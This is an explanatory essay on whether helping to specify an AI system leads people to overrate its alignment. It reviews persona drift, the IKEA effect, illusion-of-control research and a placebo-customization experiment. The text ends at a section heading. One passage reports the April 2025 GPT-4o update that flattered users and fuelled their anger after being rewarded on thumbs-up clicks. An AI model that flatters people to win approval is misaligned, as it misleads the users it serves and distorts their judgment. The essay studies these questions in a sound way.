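# Does helping to specify an AI system inflate the belief that it is aligned?

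## What it means to overrate a system one helped to specify

Developers train large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to have a general-purpose manner. People can change that manner by writing standing instructions, describing a character for the model to play, rating its answers, or helping to draft the principles on which a developer trains it. A specifier is anyone who does any of this in order to shape the system. Alignment here means only the degree to which the system then does what the specifier wants. It is an open question whether helping to specify a system leads people to overestimate its alignment.

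The designer MC Dean gives an ordinary example in *Tuning Your AI Instrument* (2026). Dean spent months writing design decisions into files that the model reads before it starts work: which components exist, when to break the spacing scale, what a good image crop looks like. One day Dean typed "make this beautiful" at a half-built feature and got something that looked right. A friend typed the same words into the same model and got something that reminded Dean of a takeaway menu from 2012. Dean's explanation is that a model set up this way "already knows your judgment and your taste".

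The friend's poor result makes it plausible that the files improved the output, but this is a single comparison, and the friend lacked Dean's components and automatic checks as well as the notes on taste. The anecdote doesn't show whether the model has Dean's judgment, because that would have to be tested on requests Dean has not made yet, and it contains none. Many people talk this way about assistants they have set up. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, questioned 169 people who had customized an AI, and one wrote that customized systems "recognise what you are exactly looking for".

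### How a specification reaches behaviour

A prompt is text that the model reads along with the user's request when it generates a reply. It doesn't change the model itself. A persona, meaning a described character, style or set of traits, usually works the same way. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises users of a program that runs AI agents to put tone, opinions and bluntness into one file, which the program inserts into normal sessions. Nous Research documents how its own agent, Hermes, handles such a file. At the start of a session, Hermes reads the file, scans it for hidden hostile commands, shortens it if necessary, and places it first in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. If the file is empty, Hermes uses a built-in identity.

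A constitution is a written set of principles for training or steering a model. A developer can include it in the model's standing instructions or use it earlier, during training. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude itself uses the document to produce training material for later models: conversations to which the principles are relevant, replies that fit them, and rankings of possible replies. The constitution therefore affects behaviour indirectly, through examples that a model derived from it, and Anthropic asks readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality" in mind.

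*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's commentary on its written account of intended model behaviour, gives four reasons for such a gap in the company's own case. Training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches conflicting behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. This last problem is hard for a specifier to detect, because what the specifier sees is right outputs on the cases already tried.

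Ratings influence a model in another way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users have been one of these signals. Each click therefore has a small influence on a future model, combined with the clicks of many other users and with signals that OpenAI chose and weighted.

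The developer's training also shapes the result, whichever route the specifier takes. OpenAI explicitly separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can, and it has warned users that the model can refuse or ignore custom instructions that would break its usage policies. Developers also train models heavily to be helpful and harmless, and according to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), the resulting habits pull models back toward an educated, accommodating assistant even when the system prompt asks them to play a six-year-old or a struggling student.

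Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, measured how that pull develops over a conversation. They ran 100 scripted dialogues of 100 user turns each through three models that are now old (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with no persona (the default), a sarcastic persona and a cold persona. Another language model scored the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. Over the first 33 turns, the cold persona cut empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points compared with the default, but it grew warmer in all three models as the conversations went on. The sarcastic persona began about 2.8 points from the default in DeepSeek and GPT and ended little more than one point away, while in Gemini it hardly changed. A language model wrote the user turns, and newer models may maintain a persona better. Still, anyone who approved one of these personas after a ten-minute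 trial would have seen it at its strongest.

### Belief and behaviour as separate quantities

Because no way of putting a specification into a system guarantees that the system will follow it, the specifier's beliefs and the system's behavior need to be measured separately. Perceived alignment is how well a person believes a system reflects what they want or would say. Measured alignment is how often the system does what that person wants or would say, checked independently of their impression. The check needs questions or situations that played no part in writing or adjusting the specification. Otherwise, it mostly measures how thoroughly the specifier fixed problems in the cases already used.

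The calibration gap is perceived alignment minus measured alignment, on the same scale and for the same cases. A positive gap means that the person overrates the system. The participation effect is the difference in perceived alignment of the same system between someone who helped to specify it and a comparable person who did not.

What counts as a match depends on the system's job. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, distinguishes a model that acts for a person from one that stands in as the person. The first succeeds, Fell writes, if the person feels well served. A stand-in succeeds if it gives the answers the person would have given. Dean says that working with a model never produces quite what Dean would have made alone, and counts this as an attraction, but in a stand-in that difference would be an error. A personal agent, which someone sets up to answer or act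 on their behalf, may have to meet both standards because it serves its owner by speaking as its owner.

Another difficulty with stand-ins, which Fell also raises, is that people answer the same question differently on different days, especially on unfamiliar subjects. If someone would repeat only 90 of their own 100 answers a week later, an agent that had copied the first set perfectly would score 90 against the second. Measured alignment depends on the answers a person gave on one occasion, so a shortfall of a few points may come from the person's inconsistency.

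### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a woman writes a page of instructions for a personal agent that will answer opinion surveys as her. She predicts that the agent will answer 85 of 100 new questions as she would. A second person, who has read the same page and watched the same trial runs, predicts 78. The woman answers the questions herself without seeing the agent's replies, and her answers match the agent's on 70.

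| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Her calibration gap | 85 − 70 | 15 |
| The outsider's calibration gap | 78 − 70 | 8 |
| Participation effect | 85 − 78 | 7 |

The specifier's gap is always the outsider's gap plus the participation effect, here 15 = 8 + 7. So more than half of her error did not come from having written the page. An outsider who only read it also made an error of 8 points, perhaps because the trial runs went well or because fluent answers are persuasive. Researchers who tested only specifiers would find the 15-point gap and might attribute all of it to participation.

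Without the agent's score, a difference in belief between specifiers and others cannot show which of them is mistaken. If the agent had matched her on 85 questions and both predictions had stayed the same, the participation effect would still be 7 points, but she would be exactly right and the outsider would be too pessimistic.

Chance also has some effect on a score based on a hundred questions. An agent with a true long-run rate of 70 per cent would typically score four or five matches above or below that on any given set. Her 15-point overestimate is well outside that range, and the outsider's 8-point overestimate is less clearly so. The 7-point difference between them may mean only that one of them is more optimistic. Estimating a participation effect takes many pairs, and a yoked design provides them by matching each specifier with someone who receives the same configuration without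 choosing it.

### When greater confidence is justified

Helping to specify a system can make it better. Dean's files held facts about components and spacing that no model could have guessed, and a person who has supplied such facts should expect more from the result than someone using the default. This is not a participation effect as defined above, since the outsider judges the same improved system. But it confounds any comparison between people who customize and people who do not, because the customizers may rate their system more highly when it really is better for them.

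Specifying a system also teaches people about it. The woman in the example knows which of her opinions she described carefully and which she left out, and she may have watched early drafts fail. About 70 per cent of the people Skjuve and colleagues questioned had changed their first customization after finding it unsatisfactory, so they had seen evidence against their systems as well as for them. A specifier with that experience could reasonably be more or less confident than an outsider. The example therefore compares the woman with an equally informed outsider, though no real outsider could know quite as much, because nobody can pass on everything they know about their own opinions.

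Some evidence suggests that people's sense of fit can be accurate. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes personas that an AI built from people's own chats. On personalized questions, these personas reached 77 per cent alignment, against 25 per cent for contrasting "anti-personas", and participants could reliably pick out the one that sounded like them without seeing the labels. Participants had not written the personas, so attachment to their own work cannot explain the result. But telling a persona that resembles you from its opposite is much easier than telling an agent that will match on 85 questions from one that will match on 70.

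When an agent gets a question wrong, its specifier adds a corrective sentence and tries again. If the second answer is right, that is good evidence that the agent can now handle that question, but little evidence that it will handle the next one. Fell suspects that something like this happened in a co-design study of household-energy agents, where most participants had just seen good answers when their sessions ended.

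### Why the usual measures are not interchangeable

Researchers can easily ask people to predict the number of matches, but they more often record satisfaction, trust, perceived accuracy or reliance, each of which can change even if alignment does not.

User satisfaction failed publicly as a measure of success in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its GPT-4o model. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The users' approval was genuine, which is a problem for the idea that a system acting for someone succeeds when that person feels well served, at least if the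 feeling comes within minutes of the answer.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and from appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They argue that measures of trust do not show whether reliance is appropriate. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, an experiment with 1,000 participants, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) found that people rated assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy and more competent. We should therefore expect people who write their own views into a system's persona to trust the system more, whether or not it has become any better at the work.

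Perceived accuracy is a belief about how often a system is correct. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) uses estimated accuracy as an indirect measure of trust, a common shortcut in this field. However, a system can easily be accurate without being aligned, or the reverse. For example, an assistant can get every fact right but use a tone its specifier hates, or defend the specifier's position with incorrect figures.

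Reliance is how far a person acts on a system's output, whatever they say they believe about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI advisor, and then answered those five again. Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion followed a consistently right advisor 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the wrong advisor 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent, so frequent reliance did not indicate that the advice was good.

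People's reliance on an AI also reveals little about their attitude toward it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's scores on trust scales and their tendency to follow an AI's recommendation, which leaves over four-fifths of the variation unexplained. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because its social advantages outweighed their doubts about its knowledge. Chat logs have a similar limitation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users type next but leave private beliefs largely unobserved. A specifier may stop correcting an assistant because they think it finally understands or because they have given up.

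## Psychology experiments on making and choosing things

Psychologists have studied how people judge things they have made or chosen, such as furniture, T-shirts and lottery tickets. The experiments usually measured how much people would pay for a thing, how much they liked it, or how likely they thought they were to win. Only a few measured how well the result matched what people wanted, and those relied on participants' own impressions.

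### Assembling boxes, cranes and Lego

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave that name to people's tendency to value a product more when they have assembled it themselves. They had some of 52 students assemble a plain black IKEA storage box and gave the others an identical box ready-made. Each student then bid for their box, and the experimenters drew a price at random. Students who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and kept the box, and the others went without. People do best in this procedure by bidding what the box is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

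Builders bid 78 cents on average, 63 per cent more than the 48 cents non-builders bid. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5 for non-builders. The box came in only one form, so nobody could have adapted it to their taste.

In the next experiment, beginners folded an origami crane or frog and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Outsiders who didn't know who had folded the paper bid 5 cents for the same objects. Outsiders bid 27 cents for cranes and frogs made by experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued the experts' work.

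Norton and colleagues also checked whether builders knew that their origami was nearly worthless and simply wanted to keep it. They asked 14 more students to fold cranes, bid on them, and guess what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid 19 cents and guessed 21. If the non-builders' 5-cent bids in the main experiment are a fair guide, that guess was about four times too high. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring a calibration gap, because it tests a belief that can be wrong rather than how much people like their own cranes. But the sample was very small, and the researchers didn't ask non-builders to guess. People often assume that others share their tastes, so someone who liked a crane they hadn't folded might have guessed just as badly.

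The effect seems to depend on completing the task. Norton and colleagues gave 118 students small Lego sets that were already built, that they had to build, or that they had to build and then take apart. The students worked in pairs and bid against each other for both partners' sets.

| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
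| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who built a set and left it standing bid reliably more for their own set than for their partner's. Those who took theirs apart had handled the bricks for longer, so the time spent handling them cannot explain the builders' high bids. In a final experiment with 39 students, some assembled an IKEA box completely and others had to stop two steps from the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, while the others bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that people value what they make when their work succeeds, probably because success makes them feel competent.

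These amounts are rough. The finishers in the last experiment bid nearly twice as much as the builders in the first, for much the same box. That difference is larger than the one assembly made in the first experiment. Nobody in the last experiment had a ready-made box, so some of the drop from $1.46 to 59 cents may only reflect that an unfinished box is worth less than a finished one.

*Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023) summarizes several later studies that found similar effects in other settings. Marsh and colleagues found that the IKEA effect emerges at about age five and, among five- and six-year-olds, did not depend on how much effort the task took. Sun and Sundar found that people who set up a robot themselves tended to rate it more favourably, partly because they felt that they owned it and had accomplished something. In Tsumura and Yamada's own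 experiment, participants felt more empathy for a Lego robot after building it, alone or with a partner. Liking a robot or feeling empathy for it is very different from believing that it will do what one wants.

Wald and colleagues let people customize a chatbot, a task closer to prompt-writing. Customizing had no direct effect on trust, although how human the chatbot seemed was an important intermediate factor. If labour alone made people trust a system, customizing should have had a direct effect.

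### Separating authorship from a better fit

Someone who pays extra for a T-shirt of their own design may be paying for the satisfaction of having designed it, or just for a shirt that suits them better. Researchers have to separate these two explanations before they can call any of the extra a bias. Norton and colleagues avoided this problem by using an IKEA box that nobody could customize. The problem applies to prompts, though, because they are useful for making a system suit one person.

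*The “I Designed It Myself” Effect in Mass Customization* (Franke, Schreier and Kaiser, 2010) began with interviews of 37 students who had just designed a scarf, T-shirt or phone cover with online tools. When asked why they liked the result, 70 per cent mentioned having made it, and 62 per cent gave other reasons, chiefly that it suited their taste. In 38 per cent of cases, both reasons played a part or the researchers found it hard to tell them apart. One student was proud to have "designed something so beautiful", a comment about both authorship and quality.

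Franke and colleagues dealt with this by asking all the students in their next experiment to bid on the same college T-shirt. Some only looked at it on a poster. Others spent about 23 minutes copying it in a web design tool, where they created four pieces of text, uploaded a logo and put everything in the right place. They then bid on the shirt they had made. The researchers excluded the few who failed to copy it properly, so the remaining shirts looked the same as the one on the poster. Students who only saw the poster bid €4.75 on average, while those who had copied the shirt bid €6.85, over 40 per cent more.

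Students who spent 23 minutes copying a design might have bid more for their shirt because the design had become familiar, because they enjoyed the task, or because the experimenters had paid attention to them. To test this, Franke and colleagues had another group of students copy the shirt in the same way but bid on the one on the poster. These students bid €5.26, not reliably more than those who had done no copying. Most of the extra money therefore appears to come from regarding the shirt as one's own work. The evidence for this is not overwhelming, because the difference between €5.26 and the €6.85 bid by students who bid on their own copies only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

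Another limitation of the experiment matters more for AI. Franke and colleagues asked the students how well the shirt suited them before anyone had copied it. This confirmed that the groups started with similar tastes, but it means the experiment cannot show whether copying a design makes people think it suits them better, which is the closest a T-shirt study could come to a participation effect.

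In one experiment, some of 116 students designed the graphics for skis as they pleased, and others chose from 28 professional designs. Students who made their own graphics bid €74 for them, while those who chose bid €46. When asked afterwards, those who made their own also rated the fit with their taste higher, at 5.45 against 4.16 on a seven-point scale, and reported much more pride, at 3.93 against 1.27. Pride and fit both helped to explain the higher bids, but the tedium of designing did not.

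A gap of 1.3 points in perceived fit could mean that free design gave people skis they really preferred, or that pride made ordinary skis look better to their designers. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the designer's opinion was the only measure of fit. Users' ratings of assistants they have customized have the same problem.

Two more experiments show that authorship matters more when the result is good and when people have more freedom in designing it. Franke and colleagues repeated the T-shirt test with 129 students, using an attractive design and a mediocre one. Copying the attractive shirt raised bids from €5.35 to €10.25, and copying the mediocre one raised them from €5.24 to €7.18. In the other experiment, 66 students designed watch faces. Those who could only combine ready-made backgrounds, dials and numerals, with 4,320 possible results, bid €19. Those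 who could also upload pictures and draw freely bid €30, and only part of the difference was associated with a better reported fit to their preferences.

Enjoying the design process can also lead people to bid more for a product. In *Why Customers Value Mass-customized Products*, Franke and Schreier (2010) had 186 people design scarves and bid for them in real auctions. Bids depended on how well people expected the scarf to suit them and how much they had enjoyed designing it. Someone who enjoys experimenting with an AI persona might likewise grow fond of it for reasons unrelated to its replies.

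Researchers could easily adapt the T-shirt experiment to prompts. Everyone would receive the same page of instructions for an agent meant to answer as a particular person, along with a description of that person. Some participants would only read the instructions, and the rest would type them out. Half of the typists would then judge the agent they had set up, and the other half would judge an identical agent that they believed a stranger had set up. All participants would predict how many of 100 new questions the agent would answer as the person would. If typists gave higher predictions for "their" agent, a better fit could not be the reason, because both groups of typists would be judging the same agent.

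Copying instructions is a weak form of authorship, and the watch face results suggest that people respond more strongly when they have real freedom. But letting people write their own prompts would bring back the difference in fit. Nobody measured fit for the skis, but researchers can measure it for an agent by having the writer answer the new questions without seeing the agent's replies and counting the matches. They can then let people write freely and still find out whether the higher ratings were deserved.

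### Choosing a lottery ticket

Research on games of chance is more relevant to the belief that an AI system is aligned, because players estimate something that can be checked. Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) defined the illusion as expecting a personal chance of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that people would feel too confident in a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as choice, competition, familiar materials or personal involvement.

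*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment, in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets picturing football players. The design was yoked: 27 workers chose their ticket, and 26 received one that matched a chooser's. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. Choosers wanted an average of $8.67 and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

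In another experiment, Langer varied involvement instead of choice. Some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket one at a time over successive days, and others learned all three at once. Langer offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with clearly better odds. Those who had learned their numbers over several days were more confident of winning, and 64 per cent of them kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Someone who has adjusted an AI's persona for a week and won't try a better default would be making a similar mistake.

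Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that Langer's buy-back price may not measure expected success. A person who picked a favourite player's picture might have wanted to keep it. People also tend to regret active decisions more, so a chooser might have dreaded selling a ticket that went on to win. Either motive would raise the price without any illusion about the odds. Similarly, affection for a prompt would make someone reluctant to delete it, even if they had no illusion about how well it worked.

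Other researchers have had mixed results when testing Langer's findings. A 2015 blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes a report by Kühberger and colleagues on four failed attempts to replicate the effect of choice and related work. In *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, Chodzyńska and Polak (2020) could not reproduce Langer's result that familiar symbols increase confidence. They did find some illusion of control, and telling people the exact odds reduced but did not remove it. In *Click’n’Roll*, the economists Filippin and Crosetto let some participants control how a risky gamble was resolved and found no illusion of control.

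Against this, Wohl and Enzle report in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) that having a choice made people feel luckier and raised their estimated chance of winning. Langer and Roth described a related effect, in which early success at a game of chance makes people think they are good at it. Eben, Chen and colleagues reproduced this effect with coin tosses in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, although it was smaller than in the original. This result may be more relevant to prompts than the football tickets are. If the first few replies happen to be good, the person who wrote the prompt may credit the prompt for what was due to luck or the underlying model.

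### Does choosing change what people believe?

Klusowski and colleagues tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, and published their plans in advance. They expected the effect to be robust. In the first seven experiments, people either chose or were given a lottery number or colour, then rated their chances, bet part of a 50-cent bonus, or did both. The researchers tried known odds, odds that were hard to work out, and unknowable odds. Choice made no reliable difference in any of these seven. In the largest samples, choosers rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale and the others at 5.45.

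The same researchers ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose or received one of four identical-looking chocolates, which they believed might have different flavours. Choosers did not expect to enjoy their chocolate significantly more than recipients did, and did not enjoy it more when they ate it. When a separate group had the option of choosing, 69 per cent asked for a random chocolate instead.

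A null result can mean that the questions were too blunt to detect an effect, so Klusowski and colleagues also ran versions in which choosing gave people some control. In these versions, people did respond to choice. In one, when each of six lottery numbers had a 35 per cent chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent and choosers could pick the best number, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20. In another, people looked at pictures of chocolates with or without labels. Without labels, choosing hardly affected how much people expected to enjoy the chocolates. With labels, choosers rated their expected enjoyment at 7.84 out of nine, and non-choosers rated theirs at 6.04.

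The apparent exceptions came when participants estimated the exact probability that their box, one of two to four identical boxes, contained a one-dollar prize. In four experiments, people who chose their box gave higher estimates than people who were assigned one. With three boxes, for instance, choosers averaged 35.6 per cent and the others averaged 32.1 per cent. Most participants gave the correct odds, so a minority produced the difference.

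Klusowski and colleagues explain the apparent effect of choosing without any change of belief. Suppose that, before the game starts, 30 people in every 100 favour one of three boxes, giving it a 50 per cent chance of winning and the others 25 per cent each. The other 70 people think all three boxes are equally likely to win. If people can choose, the 30 take the box they favour, and the average estimate for one's own box is about 38 per cent. If a computer assigns the boxes at random, only a third of those 30 get their favourite, and the average is 33 per cent. Choosing therefore appears to raise the average estimate by 5 points even though nobody's beliefs about the boxes have changed.

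Two final experiments tested this by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. About 33 per cent of participants in one and 26 per cent in the other already thought the boxes unequal, although the instructions said otherwise. Klusowski and colleagues also compared the estimates people gave for whichever box they thought best. If choosing creates an illusion, this estimate should rise after a choice, but it did not. In the first of these experiments it was 39.9 per cent before selection and 38.4 per cent after.

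This is a serious difficulty for studies of AI, because a yoked design does not remove it. Langer's experiment was yoked, but giving each non-chooser a ticket that matches a chooser's does not equalize their hunches. Someone who believes that a long, detailed persona makes a model more faithful will write one and then expect a great deal of it. A partner who receives the same text may not share that belief, and so may expect less. The difference would meet the definition of a participation effect, even though writing the persona did not cause it. To find out whether writing a prompt raises expectations, researchers would have to ask people what they expect of various possible prompts before they write one.

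Klusowski and colleagues tested only choice, and they say that competition, familiarity or active involvement might still produce an illusion of control. Someone who writes and revises a prompt is much more involved than someone who clicks on a box. Clark and Wohl accept that "the sheer act of choosing changes very little", but they think this leaves most of Langer's idea intact, since choice was only one of several things that she thought could make a game of chance feel like more than luck. Lottery players who pick family birthdays already believe in those numbers. On this view, choosing lets people act on a mistaken belief, which is a problem whether or not choosing created it.

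### Too much confidence and too little

Lotteries have another drawback as a model for AI. Players have no control over the draw, so any error about control has to be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore asked what people believe when they do have some control. *The illusion of the illusion of control*, a post by Collins (2016), describes how participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, with the click working 0, 15, 85 or 100 per cent of the time. They overestimated their control at 0 and 15 per cent, underestimated it at 85 per cent and judged it accurately at 100 per cent.

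Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate control imperfectly and that earlier researchers had studied only situations where imperfect estimates come out too high. The paper warrants caution because Gino has been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record who handled the data in joint papers, Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for this one. Moore also reports that a direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies largely reproduced the original results.

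The same limits apply to perceived alignment. An owner cannot underrate an agent that matches them on none of 100 questions, or overrate one that matches them on all 100. Experimenters who test only weak systems may therefore find overconfidence both in people who helped specify the system and in people who did not. Gino and colleagues did not study whether helping to specify a system adds to this overconfidence.

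Someone who writes a prompt can also have a great deal of control over an AI system without the system being aligned. For example, an instruction to be brief may cut every reply in half and remove details the writer needed. The writer would be wrong to conclude from the size of this effect that the system now does what they want.

### What follows for someone who writes a prompt

None of these experiments included both a specification and an outcome to compare with it. People value a crane without thinking that it meets a written standard, and a lottery ticket contains no instructions to check the draw against. A lottery player is more like the user of a placebo control, a setting that does nothing, than like someone whose prompt changes most of a model's replies. The labelled chocolates come closest, because people chose them for a stated property, but those participants had every reason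 to believe the labels. A person who labels a persona "cold" has no such assurance, and Reani and colleagues found that a cold persona can grow warmer over a hundred turns.

The explanations still predict different things about the woman and the outsider in the earlier example, who both forecast how often her survey agent would match her.

| Explanation | Effect on the woman's attachment to the prompt | Effect on her forecast |
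|---|---|---|
| People value work they have finished | She is reluctant to give it up once it works | None beyond the outsider's |
| People value being the author | She is more attached if she wrote freely and likes the replies | Uncertain, since pride might colour her sense of fit |
| Involvement creates an illusion of control | None necessarily | Higher than the outsider's, even for edits that change nothing |
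| People act on beliefs they already hold | None necessarily | Higher than the outsider's, but no higher than before she wrote it |
| People estimate control imperfectly | None necessarily | Too high for a poor agent, too low for a good one, with the same error in the outsider |

Asking the woman only how much she would pay to keep the prompt could confirm the first two explanations, but it would not measure her forecast. She might refuse to swap the prompt for a better one even though she knows it gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, just as most people who keep an ugly mug they made don't think it is a good mug.

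In the example, the woman forecast 85 matches and the agent achieved 70. This is evidence that imperfect estimation doesn't fully explain her error, at least if forecasts of alignment behave like judgments of control, because people should then tend to underrate a fairly high score like 70. The outsider's forecast of 78 was also too high, so something else must have made the agent look better than it was to both of them. The difference of 7 between their forecasts could come from the woman's involvement or from a belief she held before she started, and only a forecast made beforehand would help to decide which.

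It is also harder to say when a prompt is finished than when an IKEA box is assembled, because the writer can always add another sentence. In practice people probably stop when a reply pleases them, so Norton and colleagues would expect attachment to appear just when the writer has seen the agent succeed. If a researcher asks for a forecast then, both the writer's pride and the recent good reply will influence it. Asking some writers at that point and others straight after a failure would help separate the two influences, provided that both groups had seen equally good replies overall.

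Sharing the work may weaken people's attachment to what they make. Norton and colleagues suggest that each person feels less ownership of a project when many people contribute, but they did not test this, and every builder in their experiments worked alone. The idea would apply to a constitution with hundreds of contributors, although having a voice in a decision may affect people's view of the outcome in other ways. The objects in the experiments also did nothing once they were finished, whereas the writer of a prompt gets more evidence about it with every reply.

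## Experiments with settings that do nothing

People may think highly of a system because their settings really improved it. Researchers can rule this out with a placebo control, a setting that does not do what users think it does. Some participants use the setting, others do not, and both groups receive the same output. If the groups then differ in what they believe about the system or how closely they follow it, the difference cannot come from a real improvement.

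These experiments work only if participants believe the setting has an effect, so the output has to be hard to judge. With a volume control, for example, they would soon notice that it did nothing. People who don't use the setting should also see a configuration that they find equally sensible, because it is reasonable to expect less of a badly configured system. The setting must not accidentally help its users, for instance by giving them more to read.

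### A baseball adviser that ignored its users

Solomon's (2015) doctoral dissertation, *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, put a placebo setting into a prediction game. The 168 online participants had all passed a test of basic baseball knowledge. They saw detailed statistics about the teams in 12 real games, without the teams' names, and predicted each final score. An exact prediction earned 20 points. Participants lost 10 points for picking the wrong winner and one point for each run by which they misjudged either team's score. Their pay depended partly on their points.

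Before each prediction, participants received a recommended score that supposedly came from a statistical algorithm. Solomon had fixed all 12 in advance. Eight gave the true final score and were worth 20 points, while the other four named the wrong winner and were worth five. Participants knew that the recommendations averaged 15 points and varied a good deal, but not which ones were bad.

The 49 customizers chose up to five of 27 statistics, such as home runs or winning percentage, for the algorithm to emphasize in each game. They read in the instructions that good choices would improve the algorithm's performance and poor ones could harm it, but the choices had no effect. The other 119 participants saw preselected statistics with the buttons disabled and learned that earlier users had made the selections.

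Solomon ran a similar game in 2014. People who believed they had customized the algorithm followed its recommendations more often than other participants did, whether the recommendations were good or bad. But the other participants used a configuration set in advance, and they might have ignored the advice because they thought the configuration relied on the wrong baseball statistics, regardless of who had chosen those statistics.

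In the new experiment, everyone therefore began by rating how useful each of the 27 statistics would be to a computer that predicted games. Solomon then gave each non-customizer the settings of the customizer whose ratings were most similar. This yoked design pairs people with similar opinions, which partly answers Klusowski and colleagues' objection to ordinary yoking, that choosers may favour an option before they choose it. The matching was good but not perfect, since customizers still rated their chosen statistics 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale than their partners did.

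Before seeing each recommendation, participants also rated how well they expected the algorithm to do, estimated how many points its prediction would earn, and gave the probability that it would pick the right winner. These are beliefs about accuracy rather than alignment, because the algorithm's job was to predict games, not to reflect anyone's wishes. Researchers can still check them against a result.

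### More reliance without higher expectations

| Measure | Customizers compared with others | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control over the algorithm's accuracy, on a 7-point scale | 2.3 points higher | Yes |
| Expected performance before each recommendation | Almost identical | No |
| Closeness to the recommended score, on a scale with a maximum of 20 | 1.0 point closer | Yes |
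| Picking the recommended winner | 7 percentage points more often | Yes |
| Rating of the algorithm's accuracy after the game, on a 7-point scale | 0.3 points higher | No |
| Points earned | No clear difference | No |

Customizers relied on the algorithm more than non-customizers did, although they didn't think it was more accurate. Solomon calls this customization bias, a tendency to accept a system's recommendations because one has taken part in customizing it. Customizers believed that they could influence the algorithm's accuracy, but this need not have made them think it was more accurate, because the instructions had told them that their choices could do harm, and the non-customizers saw settings that looked just as sensible.

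The extra reliance did not lower customizers' overall scores. They accepted slightly more of the bad recommendations than the other participants did, but also rejected slightly fewer of the good ones. Two-thirds of the recommendations were perfect, and the same habit would probably have hurt their scores in a game with mostly bad advice.

The forecasts are fairly good evidence against a change in belief. Given Solomon's figures, customizing could have raised the predicted chance of a correct winner by roughly two percentage points, but not by much more. The accuracy ratings after the game are less conclusive, because the true difference could plausibly be anything from about zero to three-quarters of a point in the customizers' favour. Customizers also rated the algorithm as more important to their decisions, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, which fits their behaviour.

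Another experiment in the dissertation makes it unlikely that the question was too crude to detect a change in belief. Sixty-two people played the same game without any customizing. Solomon told half of them that the algorithm averaged 18 points and used complete data, and told the other half that it averaged 12 points and used data that contained errors. The first group also saw the algorithm emphasize statistics that most people considered useful, while the second saw it emphasize statistics that most people considered useless. The recommendations were the same for everyone and still averaged 15 points.

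This time the forecasts differed widely. People who had heard the favourable description expected 16.5 points per game and an 84 per cent chance of a correct winner, while the others expected 10.8 points and 68 per cent. Higher expectations also made people follow the recommendations more. The questions could therefore detect a change in belief, though a chance to configure the algorithm had hardly changed people's expectations.

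The main experiment also allows a rough check of calibration, which few studies of customization do. Customizers and non-customizers together were somewhat too optimistic about the algorithm's ability to pick winners, giving it a 73 per cent chance on average when it was right in 67 per cent of games. They underestimated its score, expecting 12.9 points when it earned 15, even though the instructions had given them the correct average. Having chosen the settings made little difference to either error.

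### Why customizers might follow advice they do not rate more highly

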